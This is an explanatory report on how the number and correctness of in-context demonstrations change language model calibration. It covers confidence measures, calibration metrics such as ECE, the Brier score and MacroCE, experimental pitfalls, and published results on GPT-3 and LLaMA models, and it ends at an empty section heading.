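# How the Number and Correctness of In-Context Demonstrations Change Language Model Calibration

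## What demonstrations, confidence and calibration are

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The user writes a prompt, which is the text the model continues. A demonstration is an example input and its answer, placed in the prompt before the question the user wants answered. Demonstrations usually make a model more accurate. They also change its confidence, and the two changes need not match. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) point out in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* that the effect of demonstrations on calibration has been studied much less than their effect on accuracy.

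### Demonstrations and in-context learning

Suppose a user wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative ones. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, only an instruction and the review:

```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: Slow to start, but I loved the ending.
Sentiment:
```

A one-shot prompt has a single demonstration before the same review:

```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

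Review: The jokes fall flat.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: Slow to start, but I loved the ending.
Sentiment:
```

A four-shot prompt has four:

```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: The jokes fall flat.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: A warm and clever script.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: I left after an hour.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: The whole cast is wonderful.
Sentiment: Positive

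Review: Slow to start, but I loved the ending.
Sentiment:
```

A k-shot prompt contains k demonstrations. The layout here adapts one from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021).

In-context learning is when a model uses demonstrations to do a task without any change to its weights, the numbers set in training. Fine-tuning, by contrast, updates the weights, typically on thousands of labeled examples. The standard definitions come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 got between 10 and 100 demonstrations, about as many as fit in its 2,048-token window. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 64.3% with no demonstrations (zero-shot), 68.0% with one (one-shot) and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from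 its demonstrations or only recognizes one from its training.

Demonstrations do not change the model's weights, so they affect its predictions only while they are in the prompt. A different set of demonstrations in effect produces a different classifier, with its own accuracy and pattern of confidence.

### Three kinds of confidence

Say the model answers "Positive" to the review about the slow start. Three common methods give a number for its confidence in that answer. The figures below are invented for illustration.

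**Token-level confidence** is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. After the final "Sentiment:", it might give 0.72 to "Positive" and 0.08 to "Negative", with the remaining 0.20 spread over all other tokens. For a task with a fixed set of labels, researchers usually discard the other tokens and rescale the label probabilities to sum to 1. Here that gives 0.90 and 0.10, so the confidence is 0.90. Some labels span several tokens or start with the same ones, such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined" in a banking task. Dhar and colleagues handle these by multiplying the probabilities of the label's tokens, after rescaling each one over the tokens that could continue a valid label.

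Confidence is harder to measure for free-form answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, observed that token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim. If a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even when the model is certain of the fact. Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and varied only the preceding text, using five open models and four question-answering datasets. Average token-level confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer and had also asked the model for a probability. A token-level confidence figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt.

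**Stated confidence**, called "verbalized confidence" in the literature, is confidence the model writes out as a number or a phrase. For example, the user adds "give the probability that your answer is correct" to the prompt, and the model writes "Positive, 85%". If the model uses phrases, the researcher has to map each one to a probability range. The scale in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten steps, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0).

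**P(True)** is the probability the model gives to "True" when someone asks it whether a proposed answer is correct. The method comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The user first collects an answer and then sends a second prompt. For the film review it would look like this:

```
Review: Slow to start, but I loved the ending.
Proposed sentiment: Positive
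Is the proposed sentiment:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed sentiment is:
```

If the model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "(A)", then P(True) is 0.80. Because the question is about the claim rather than one particular string, this method avoids much of the trouble with wording. Lin and colleagues tested a similar measure, the probability of the token "True" written after the model's answer.

The same answer has thus received 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The three numbers need not agree, and a set of demonstrations can improve one while making another worse.

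The confidence measures available to a user depend on the provider. Token-level confidence and P(True) both require token probabilities, and access to these is shrinking. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google offered them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from 3.0 Pro onward, Anthropic's Claude has never returned them, and OpenAI cut the number of top tokens it reports from 20 in GPT-4o to 5 in GPT-5.2. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the provider of Astra, a frontier model, returns an error when a user requests token probabilities. Without them, a user can still ask the same question many times and count the answers, which costs more, or rely on stated confidence. This limited access is one reason why much of the evidence on token-level confidence comes from open-weight or older models.

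### Calibration and how to compute its error

A model is well calibrated when answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence. In words: take all the answers that carry confidence p, and a fraction p of them should be correct. This is a property of a collection of answers. No single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated, since it is simply right or wrong. Overconfidence is confidence above accuracy, and underconfidence is confidence below it.

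The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Guo and colleagues credit to earlier work by Naeini and others. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so hardly any two answers share exactly the same one. ECE therefore groups answers of similar confidence into bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

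- M is the number of bins, often 10, so that the first covers confidence from 0 to 0.1, the second from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on.
- B_m is the set of answers whose confidence falls in bin m, and |B_m| is how many there are.
- n is the total number of answers, so |B_m|/n is the share of answers in the bin.
- acc(B_m) is the fraction of answers in the bin that are correct.
- conf(B_m) is the average confidence in the bin.

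For example, suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.80. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.65, and 30 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The first bin is overconfident by 0.15 and the second is underconfident by 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. A lower ECE is better, and an ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

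Over all hundred answers, average confidence is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.78, a difference of only 0.05, because the two errors partly cancel. The absolute value in the ECE formula prevents this cancellation, but it also hides whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. ECE also doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0, yet its confidence is useless for picking out mistakes. Other measures, such as AUROC and the Brier score, are used partly to detect this problem.

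### How accuracy can improve while calibration worsens

Demonstrations act on accuracy and on confidence, and calibration depends on the gap between the two. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the simplest case. If a model attaches the same confidence q to every answer and has accuracy a, then

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|.$$

Suppose a model with no demonstrations has accuracy 0.60, confidence 0.65 and an ECE of 0.05. Adding four demonstrations raises its accuracy to 0.75 and its confidence to 0.95. The model is now right more often, but its ECE has quadrupled to 0.20.

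Measured cases behave much like this, though the model is sometimes underconfident instead of overconfident. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-30B, a base model (one trained only to predict text), with zero demonstrations and with one. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, adding the demonstration raised accuracy from 0.607 to 0.930 but roughly doubled ECE, from 0.083 to 0.163. Most of that calibration error must be underconfidence. Confidence never exceeds 1, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, which was 0.07. The remaining 0.093 or more comes from underconfidence, because the model's confidence had not risen enough to match its improved accuracy. On AG News, where the model names the topic of a news story, adding one demonstration raised accuracy from 0.37 to 0.83 and cut ECE from 0.261 to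 0.043.

Dhar and colleagues found the same irregularity in newer models, where accuracy generally rose with more demonstrations while ECE moved erratically. On When2Call, which tests whether a model correctly decides when to call a software tool, ECE got worse even though accuracy held steady.

Demonstrations can also improve calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved when they went from zero to five demonstrations on multiple-choice versions of tasks from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection. Without demonstrations, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was near 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding demonstrations mainly improved its calibration and had less effect on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Whether demonstrations help or harm calibration depends on how far they move confidence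 and accuracy, and on where each starts.

A model's ECE can fall just because its accuracy rises. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared eleven models of different sizes and found that the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for all of them. On grade-school science questions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model had an accuracy of 33.7% and an ECE of 0.497, while the largest had an accuracy of 91.8% and an ECE of 0.023. The largest model's ECE was lower because its accuracy was closer to its stated confidence, not because it hedged more. Shen varied model size and not demonstrations, but a fall in ECE after adding demonstrations may also reflect only a rise in accuracy.

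### The other meaning of "calibration"

Many papers on in-context learning use "calibration" in another sense, to mean removing a model's bias toward certain labels to raise accuracy. This usage comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 favored some answers regardless of the input, such as labels that appeared often or near the end of the prompt. To measure this bias, they replaced the test review with the content-free string "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. They corrected for this by dividing each label's probability by the probability it received for "N/A".

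The method moves the boundary between labels. If the model gives a review probabilities of 0.55 for "Positive" and 0.45 for "Negative", dividing them by 0.618 and 0.382 and rescaling gives about 0.43 and 0.57, and the answer changes to "Negative". The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It never compares confidence with how often the model is right, and Zhao and colleagues say in a footnote that their goal is distinct from calibration in the statistical sense.

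The second usage has nevertheless persisted, and *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) lists a family of such corrections under "calibration". These corrections do not necessarily reduce calibration error. When Dhar and colleagues applied one to the small model Phi-4-mini-instruct, average ECE rose from 25.7% to 27.8%. A reader who sees "calibration" in a title should check whether the paper reports a calibration error or only accuracy. From here on, this report uses the word in its statistical sense.

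### Who relies on the numbers

Calibration matters to people who let a model answer alone when its confidence is above a threshold and pass the rest to a human. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that hands over to a doctor when its confidence is low. With a threshold of 0.9 and good calibration, at least about 90% of the answers that skip review will be correct. If demonstrations raise confidence more than accuracy, more errors skip review, and if confidence lags behind accuracy, people spend more time checking correct answers. Good calibration alone is not enough for this use. Shen corrected the stated confidence of the eleven models on two tasks, in some cases bringing ECE down to about 0.02, and then required a statistical guarantee that no more than 20% of the unreviewed answers would be wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and task met this requirement.

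The other group treats confidence as evidence of what a model knows. Kadavath and colleagues reason that a model with calibrated answers to questions like "do you know the answer to X?" must know something about its own knowledge. Lin and colleagues caution that a model could also be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person, without having any beliefs about its own knowledge. Research on model internals gives some support to Kadavath and colleagues' view. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that internal activity just after a model's answer contains information about its confidence beyond what is in the answer's token probabilities. For this group, a change in confidence after adding demonstrations is ambiguous, because the demonstrations may have helped the model with the question or may only have changed the confidence number it produces.

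## How to measure the effect of demonstrations on calibration

An experiment on demonstrations compares a model with itself, on the same questions, under prompts that differ only in their demonstrations. The zero-shot prompt is the usual baseline. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the test questions, the instruction, the answer options, the grading rule and the kind of confidence to record.
2. For each k, draw several sets of demonstrations from examples that are not among the test questions.
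3. Run every test question with every set, and change nothing else in the prompt.
4. For each set, compute accuracy, mean confidence, the signed difference between them, and ECE. Report the average over sets and the spread.

### Setting up the comparison

The instruction has to list the permitted labels even when there are no demonstrations. Otherwise a zero-shot model may split its probability between "Positive", "good" and "favorable", and the first demonstration will raise its confidence just by showing which word the user wants. Dhar and colleagues avoid this by listing the labels in every prompt.

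Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) point out in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that, for the Falcon models, "positive" with a space before it is a different token from "positive" without one. A researcher who looks up the wrong token will get the wrong probability for the label. A stray space after "Sentiment:" at the end of the prompt can also lower accuracy, because the tokens there no longer match those in the demonstrations.

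An experiment can choose new demonstrations for each question or use one fixed set for all of them. Zhang and colleagues sampled k new demonstrations for every test question and repeated each experiment 10 times. Dhar and colleagues also gave each question its own demonstrations, usually with 10 random seeds and 300 questions per seed, and tested randomly chosen demonstrations separately from ones similar to the question. This estimates how prompts behave on average. But many users use one fixed set, and for them pooling answers from many sets can hide calibration errors. Suppose the model's confidence is always 0.85, but its accuracy is 0.95 with one set and 0.75 with another. Each set has an ECE of 0.10, yet pooling equal numbers of answers from both gives an ECE of 0. A user who will keep one set should test each candidate set on all the questions and compute its ECE separately.

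The signed difference shows the direction of the error, which ECE leaves out. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) defines it as

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i),$$

where p_i is the confidence in answer i and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. G is simply mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence on average.

ECE can never be smaller than the absolute value of G, so published figures can be checked quickly. For LLaMA-30B with no demonstrations on CB, a language-inference task with three labels, Zhang and colleagues list a mean confidence of 0.193, an accuracy of 0.500 and an ECE of 0.069. These figures cannot all come from the same confidences, because G would be 0.193 − 0.500 = −0.307, which is larger in absolute value than the ECE. The listed entropy is also higher than three labels allow, so the mean confidence was probably computed over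 the whole vocabulary rather than the three labels. All the figures in a comparison should come from the same probabilities.

### One example under several measures

On a task with two labels, a model with no demonstrations might be right 60% of the time and give every answer a confidence of 0.65. With four demonstrations, it might be right 80% of the time and give every answer a confidence of 0.95.

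| Measure | Zero-shot | Four-shot | Effect of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 | better |
| Mean confidence | 0.65 | 0.95 | higher |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +0.05 | +0.15 | more overconfident |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.15 | worse |
| Brier score | 0.2425 | 0.1825 | better |
| Log likelihood | −0.678 | −0.640 | slightly better |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| MacroCE | 0.50 | 0.50 | none |

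ECE and the signed difference are the right metrics when someone will read the confidence as a probability. Suppose a company sends every answer with confidence below 0.9 to a human reviewer. The reviewer would check every answer from the zero-shot prompt but none from the four-shot prompt. One in five of the four-shot answers is wrong, although their confidence implies an error rate of one in twenty.

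The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. The zero-shot figure is 0.6 × 0.35² + 0.4 × 0.65² = 0.2425, and the four-shot figure is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825. To see why it improves while ECE worsens, it helps to split it into parts, as Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, do:

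$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

- Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence. Lower is better.
- Resolution is how far accuracy in those groups differs from overall accuracy. Higher is better, because it means that confidence separates likely successes from likely failures.
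- Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. It is largest when the model is right half the time.

Resolution is zero in the example, since every answer has the same confidence. Reliability rises ninefold, from 0.0025 to 0.0225, but uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The Brier score improves because the gain in accuracy outweighs the worse calibration. The Brier score is a reasonable way to choose between two whole prompts when both the answers and the confidence matter, but it does not show whether the demonstrations improved calibration.

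Adding demonstrations can also increase the uncertainty term. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan et al., 2022) tested a GPT-3 model on factual questions. Going from 2 to 64 demonstrations raised accuracy from 37.0% to 42.8% but worsened the Brier score from 0.208 to 0.221. Most of that change came from the uncertainty term, which rose from 0.233 to 0.245 as accuracy moved closer to 50%.

When accuracy is very low, a badly calibrated model can still get a good Brier score. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), LLaMA-3 answering in Chinese had the worst ECE of any language tested (0.419) but nearly the best Brier score outside English (0.196). A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.42 and gets them all wrong has a Brier score of only 0.176. The paper advises against interpreting calibration figures where accuracy is at or below chance, and some zero-shot baselines are that inaccurate.

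Papers also define the Brier score in two ways. Dhar and colleagues sum the squared errors over all the labels, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table. With two labels, their version gives exactly double the right-or-wrong version used here.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Every pair in the example is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 under both prompts. It is the measure to use when someone can review only some of the answers and wants to start with the most likely mistakes. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding 0.05 to all of them would not change it.

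Ghosh and colleagues show that a confidence measure can have a better ECE than another and still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On 842 questions answered by Qwen2.5 models, they compared stated confidence, mapped to probabilities, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but the worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147) and half the resolution. It stayed close to the models' average accuracy whether or not the answer was right.

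Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, proposed MacroCE, the macro-average calibration error, because of this weakness in ECE. It averages the error on right answers and on wrong answers separately, then takes the mean of the two:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}}\sum_{\text{right}}(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{\text{wrong}}p_i\right]$$

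In the example, the error on right answers falls from 0.35 to 0.05 and the error on wrong answers rises from 0.65 to 0.95. Their mean, the MacroCE, is 0.50 both times. It is 0.50 for any prompt under which the model gives every answer the same confidence, whatever its accuracy. Temperature scaling makes all of a model's probabilities less or more extreme by one fitted number. Si and colleagues found that it cut the ECE of a question-answering system from 27.1% to 4.0% but reduced its MacroCE only from 43.6% to 42.5%.

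MacroCE suits a user who needs a warning about wrong answers even when they are rare. It is a poor test of whether answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, because the lowest MacroCE comes from giving 1 to every answer with a better than average chance of being right and 0 to all the others, rather than from giving each answer its true probability. The two halves of MacroCE are worth reporting separately, since their mean hides a large change in the example.

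### Log likelihood

Log likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Values closer to zero are better. With two labels, a wrong answer at confidence 0.65 leaves 0.35 for the correct label, so the zero-shot average log likelihood is 0.6 × ln 0.65 + 0.4 × ln 0.35 = −0.678.

Accuracy changes only when a different label becomes the most probable. If demonstrations raise the probability of a correct label from 0.55 to 0.95, accuracy stays the same, while the log likelihood for that question rises from −0.60 to −0.05. Kossen and colleagues observed this pattern in the Falcon models on SST-2, the film-review task. Accuracy leveled off after a few demonstrations, but log likelihood kept improving and entropy kept falling. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the later demonstrations had no effect. With random labels, the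 damage is also easier to see in log likelihood than in accuracy.

Like the Brier score, log likelihood mixes accuracy with calibration, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the four-shot model had given every answer a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.95, its Brier score would be 0.196, still better than zero-shot, but its log likelihood would be −0.929, much worse than zero-shot. Kossen and colleagues also report a baseline that always predicts the labels in proportion to their frequency. For two equally common labels, this baseline gets a log likelihood of −0.693, so both prompts in the table are only slightly better than guessing by this measure.

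### Reading every k from a single pass

Testing every value of k from 0 to 100 would normally take 101 runs per question. Kossen and colleagues test all of these values in one forward pass (a single run of the model over the prompt). This works because a language model computes a prediction for every token in its input, based only on the tokens before it. The prediction for the first demonstration's label is therefore a zero-shot prediction for that demonstration's input, the prediction for the second label is a one-shot prediction for the second input, and so on.

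The researcher records where each label begins and reads the rescaled label probabilities at those positions. For labels of several tokens, Kossen and colleagues use only the first token. They checked this on "subjective", which LLaMA-7B splits into "subject" and "ive". Once the label had appeared in the prompt, the model gave "ive" a probability of 0.9998 after "subject". As in an ordinary few-shot prompt, the prompt always contains the correct labels of earlier demonstrations, even where the model would have predicted something else.

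The drawback is that each position has a different question, so in one pass the model may get the fourth input right and the fifth wrong only because the fifth is harder. Kossen and colleagues therefore averaged over 500 random sets of demonstrations, so that every position received a random sample of questions. That makes the averages comparable, but the comparison is still noisier than one that uses the same questions at every k. With 500 answers at each k and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of accuracy is about 1.8 percentage points, so a difference of two points between neighboring values of k could easily be due to chance. ECE is also noisy, and it has a further bias, described below.

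The method also needs probabilities for tokens inside the prompt, and it does not measure stated confidence. It is best for finding the values of k where calibration seems to change. A test on fixed questions can then check whether it does change at those values.

### Sampling error, bins and smooth ECE

With few questions, ECE is noisy and too high on average. Chance makes the accuracy in each bin differ from the confidence, and because ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, positive and negative differences don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with confidence near 0.8, and they all fall in one bin, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03. If narrower bins split the same answers into ten groups of ten, chance produces an ECE of about 0.10.

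*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how ECE varies with the number of questions by drawing random subsets from a set of 771. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 questions (standard deviation 0.038) and 0.240 with 500 (standard deviation 0.008). The second standard deviation is somewhat too small, because subsets of 500 out of 771 share most of their questions. With 50 questions, a difference in ECE of a few hundredths between two prompts could easily be due to chance.

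The bias in estimated ECE is largest for well-calibrated models, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). With 200 answers, an estimated ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences are distributed. Demonstrations change that distribution, so the bias may differ between the zero-shot and four-shot prompts even when the number of questions is the same.

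Each difference in a comparison needs an interval around it. For the Brier score, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) computes a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the individual squared errors by √n. For smooth ECE, it uses 1,000 paired bootstrap samples. In a paired bootstrap of two prompts, a researcher repeatedly draws test questions at random with replacement, computes the measure for both prompts on each draw, and records the difference. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. To support a claim about four demonstrations in general, rather than one particular set of four, the researcher should also resample the demonstration sets.

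The number of bins also affects the result, but usually by less. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the same predictions had an ECE of 0.133 with 5 bins, 0.143 with 10, 0.149 with 15 and 0.156 with 20, but the ranking of the three methods compared never changed. ECE is more sensitive to the number of bins when it is computed from stated confidence, because models use only a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found a relative difference of up to about 13% between GPT-5.2's ECE with 10 bins and with 20 on a multiple-choice test. With so few distinct values, each can have its own bin, which avoids having to choose the number of bins.

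Other options are a rule called ECE-sweep and bins that hold equal numbers of answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes ECE-sweep as using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

Smooth ECE measures calibration error without bins. It takes each answer's residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence, and blends it with the residuals of answers with nearby confidence, giving closer ones more weight. Confidences of 0.899 and 0.901 therefore count almost alike, whereas ordinary ECE might put them in different bins. Smooth ECE then adds up the absolute value of the blended residuals over the range from 0 to 1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the method sets the width of the blending equal to the resulting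 smooth ECE, which a short search can find.

In the worked example, smooth ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the same as ordinary ECE. Dhar and colleagues use smooth ECE as their main measure. Like ordinary ECE, it should be reported with the Brier score or AUROC.

### Signs of a misleading comparison

Testing only one set of demonstrations at each k gives weak evidence about how k affects calibration. If one four-shot prompt has a higher ECE than one two-shot prompt, the cause may be the number of demonstrations or the particular examples, and adding more test questions will not show which. A paper should report how many sets it used and how much the results varied between them.

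A change in answer format can by itself change a model's measured confidence. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and through a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, so an answer with high confidence in one format often had low confidence in another. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27% of those questions when allowed to. If the zero-shot prompt asks for a percentage and the demonstrations contain phrases, the change in format could explain any difference in confidence. A one-shot prompt is a good second baseline because it already shows the model the format.

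Reasoning text is another confound. On their reasoning tasks, Zhang and colleagues used demonstrations with written explanations, and they report that calibration gets much worse after the model generates a long explanation. The rise in ECE on those tasks may therefore come from the explanations rather than the number of examples. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added only an instruction to think step by step, with no demonstrations. ECE fell slightly, from 30.3% to 29.6%, but MacroCE rose from 54.6% to 62.3%. Their MacroCE figures may be unreliable, because another table in the paper lists a value of 106.3%, which is impossible for confidences between 0 and 1. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs four prompts: one with demonstrations only, one with reasoning only, one with both, and one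 with neither.

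## Choosing how many demonstrations to give

No single number of demonstrations gives the best calibration on every task. Accuracy usually rises with more demonstrations, quickly at first and then slowly. ECE is much less predictable, and its largest changes tend to come with the first one or two demonstrations. So anyone who needs reliable confidence estimates should test several values of k on their own task. Published results are mainly useful for deciding which values to test.

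### Early tests on Anthropic's models and GPT-3

Early studies disagreed about whether demonstrations improve calibration. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench. Their prompts listed the answer options with letters, so the model only had to assign probabilities to "(A)", "(B)" and so on. Calibration was typically good with no demonstrations and better with five. This comparison leaves out one to four demonstrations, the range where later studies found the most calibration problems. It also pools all the tasks into one calibration curve, so overconfidence on one task can offset underconfidence on another.

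Si and colleagues got a less encouraging result later that year. They tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The model wrote free-form answers, and they measured its confidence in each answer as the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 11.7 |
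| 4 | 38.3 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 38.8 | 24.4 |
| 16 | 40.5 | 18.9 |
| 64 | 42.8 | 13.4 |

Accuracy hardly changed between four and eight demonstrations, but ECE nearly doubled. Most of the calibration error was overconfidence. If all of it was, mean confidence rose from about 52% with four demonstrations to 63% with eight, and had fallen to 56% with 64. The paper gives one figure for each k and doesn't report how much results varied across different sets of demonstrations, so ECE may have been highest with eight only by chance. The task mattered at least as much as k. In what appears to be the same 16-shot setup, ECE was 3.8% on TriviaQA and 25.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts.

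In their 2024 work on fact-and-reflection prompting, Zhao and colleagues found that whether more demonstrations improve calibration can depend on the measure. They gave text-davinci-003, another GPT-3 model, a varying number of demonstrations. ECE fell as the number grew, but MacroCE, which averages the errors on right and wrong answers separately, did not. Their explanation is that demonstrations help with questions the model can answer, but may only raise its confidence on questions it cannot answer.

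Demonstrations can lower ECE without improving MacroCE. Suppose they raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80, average confidence in right answers from 0.70 to 0.85, and average confidence in wrong answers from 0.60 to 0.75. Mean confidence minus accuracy shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03, so ECE may well fall. MacroCE stays at 0.45 because the extra confidence in wrong answers cancels the improvement on right ones. The model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to spot because it is more confident in them. The evidence for this pattern in the fact-and-reflection paper is thin, since its two test sets had only 229 and 100 questions.

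### LLaMA from zero to eight demonstrations

The most detailed results come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested the base model LLaMA-30B with up to eight demonstrations. The first four tasks below are text classification, including RTE, in which the model judges whether one text follows from another. The other four are question answering, with demonstrations that included written reasoning. Of these, StrategyQA has true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer, and the other three have multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge or school science.

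| Task | ECE, k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Accuracy, k = 0 | Accuracy, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.370 | 0.855 |
| RTE | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.672 | 0.752 |
| CB | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.216 | 0.217 | 0.192 | 0.181 | 0.500 | 0.796 |
| SST-2 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.080 | 0.607 | 0.964 |
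| StrategyQA | 0.204 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.450 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.253 | 0.283 | 0.289 | 0.356 | 0.653 |
| World Tree | 0.112 | 0.211 | 0.251 | 0.185 | 0.206 | – | 0.534 | – |
| OpenBookQA | 0.036 | 0.231 | 0.255 | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.191 | 0.386 | 0.662 |

Zhang and colleagues describe calibration as first getting worse and then getting better as demonstrations are added. SST-2 fits this description well: its ECE doubles with one demonstration, then falls steadily, and is back at its starting level with eight. No other task in the table does the same. On OpenBookQA, ECE falls from its peak but with eight demonstrations is still five times its zero-shot value. On CommonsenseQA, it reaches 0.290 with two demonstrations and is still at that level with eight. On AG News, all of the improvement comes with the first demonstration.

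The 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA behaved similarly. Across the three sizes and eight tasks, ECE rose with the first demonstration in 21 of 24 cases. Eight-shot results are available for 16 of those 21 cases, and ECE was back at or below its zero-shot value in only two of them. The later fall in ECE is therefore usually partial in these models.

LLaMA-30B's low calibration error without demonstrations is not a good reason to leave them out. The model got only 38.6% of the OpenBookQA questions right, where guessing among four options would get 25%. Its ECE was 0.036, so its mean confidence was also close to 39%. That confidence was suitably low, but a model that is usually wrong is not much use to someone who wants answers.

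For a user who will give at least one demonstration, the more useful comparison is between one and eight. Accuracy was higher with eight in all 19 cases with figures for both, and ECE was lower in 14 of them.

The direction of the error also differs between tasks. On SST-2, it was mostly underconfidence with both one and eight demonstrations. On the four question-answering tasks, Zhang and colleagues report consistent overconfidence with four demonstrations.

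Small differences in these figures are not very reliable. A second table in the same paper lists LLaMA-30B's ECE on SST-2 as 0.339 with one demonstration and 0.287 with eight, instead of 0.163 and 0.080. If the second table were right, ECE would fall by about 15% instead of 51%. The lower figures are more plausible, because the eight-shot ECE on SST-2 was between 0.049 and 0.064 for three related models (LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-7B). For LLaMA-2-7B on AG News with eight demonstrations, one table lists an ECE of 0.053 and another lists 0.123. Results also varied a lot between repetitions on some tasks. On CommonsenseQA with eight demonstrations, the standard deviation over repetitions was 0.140, about half of the average ECE.

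### Newer models and small labeled datasets

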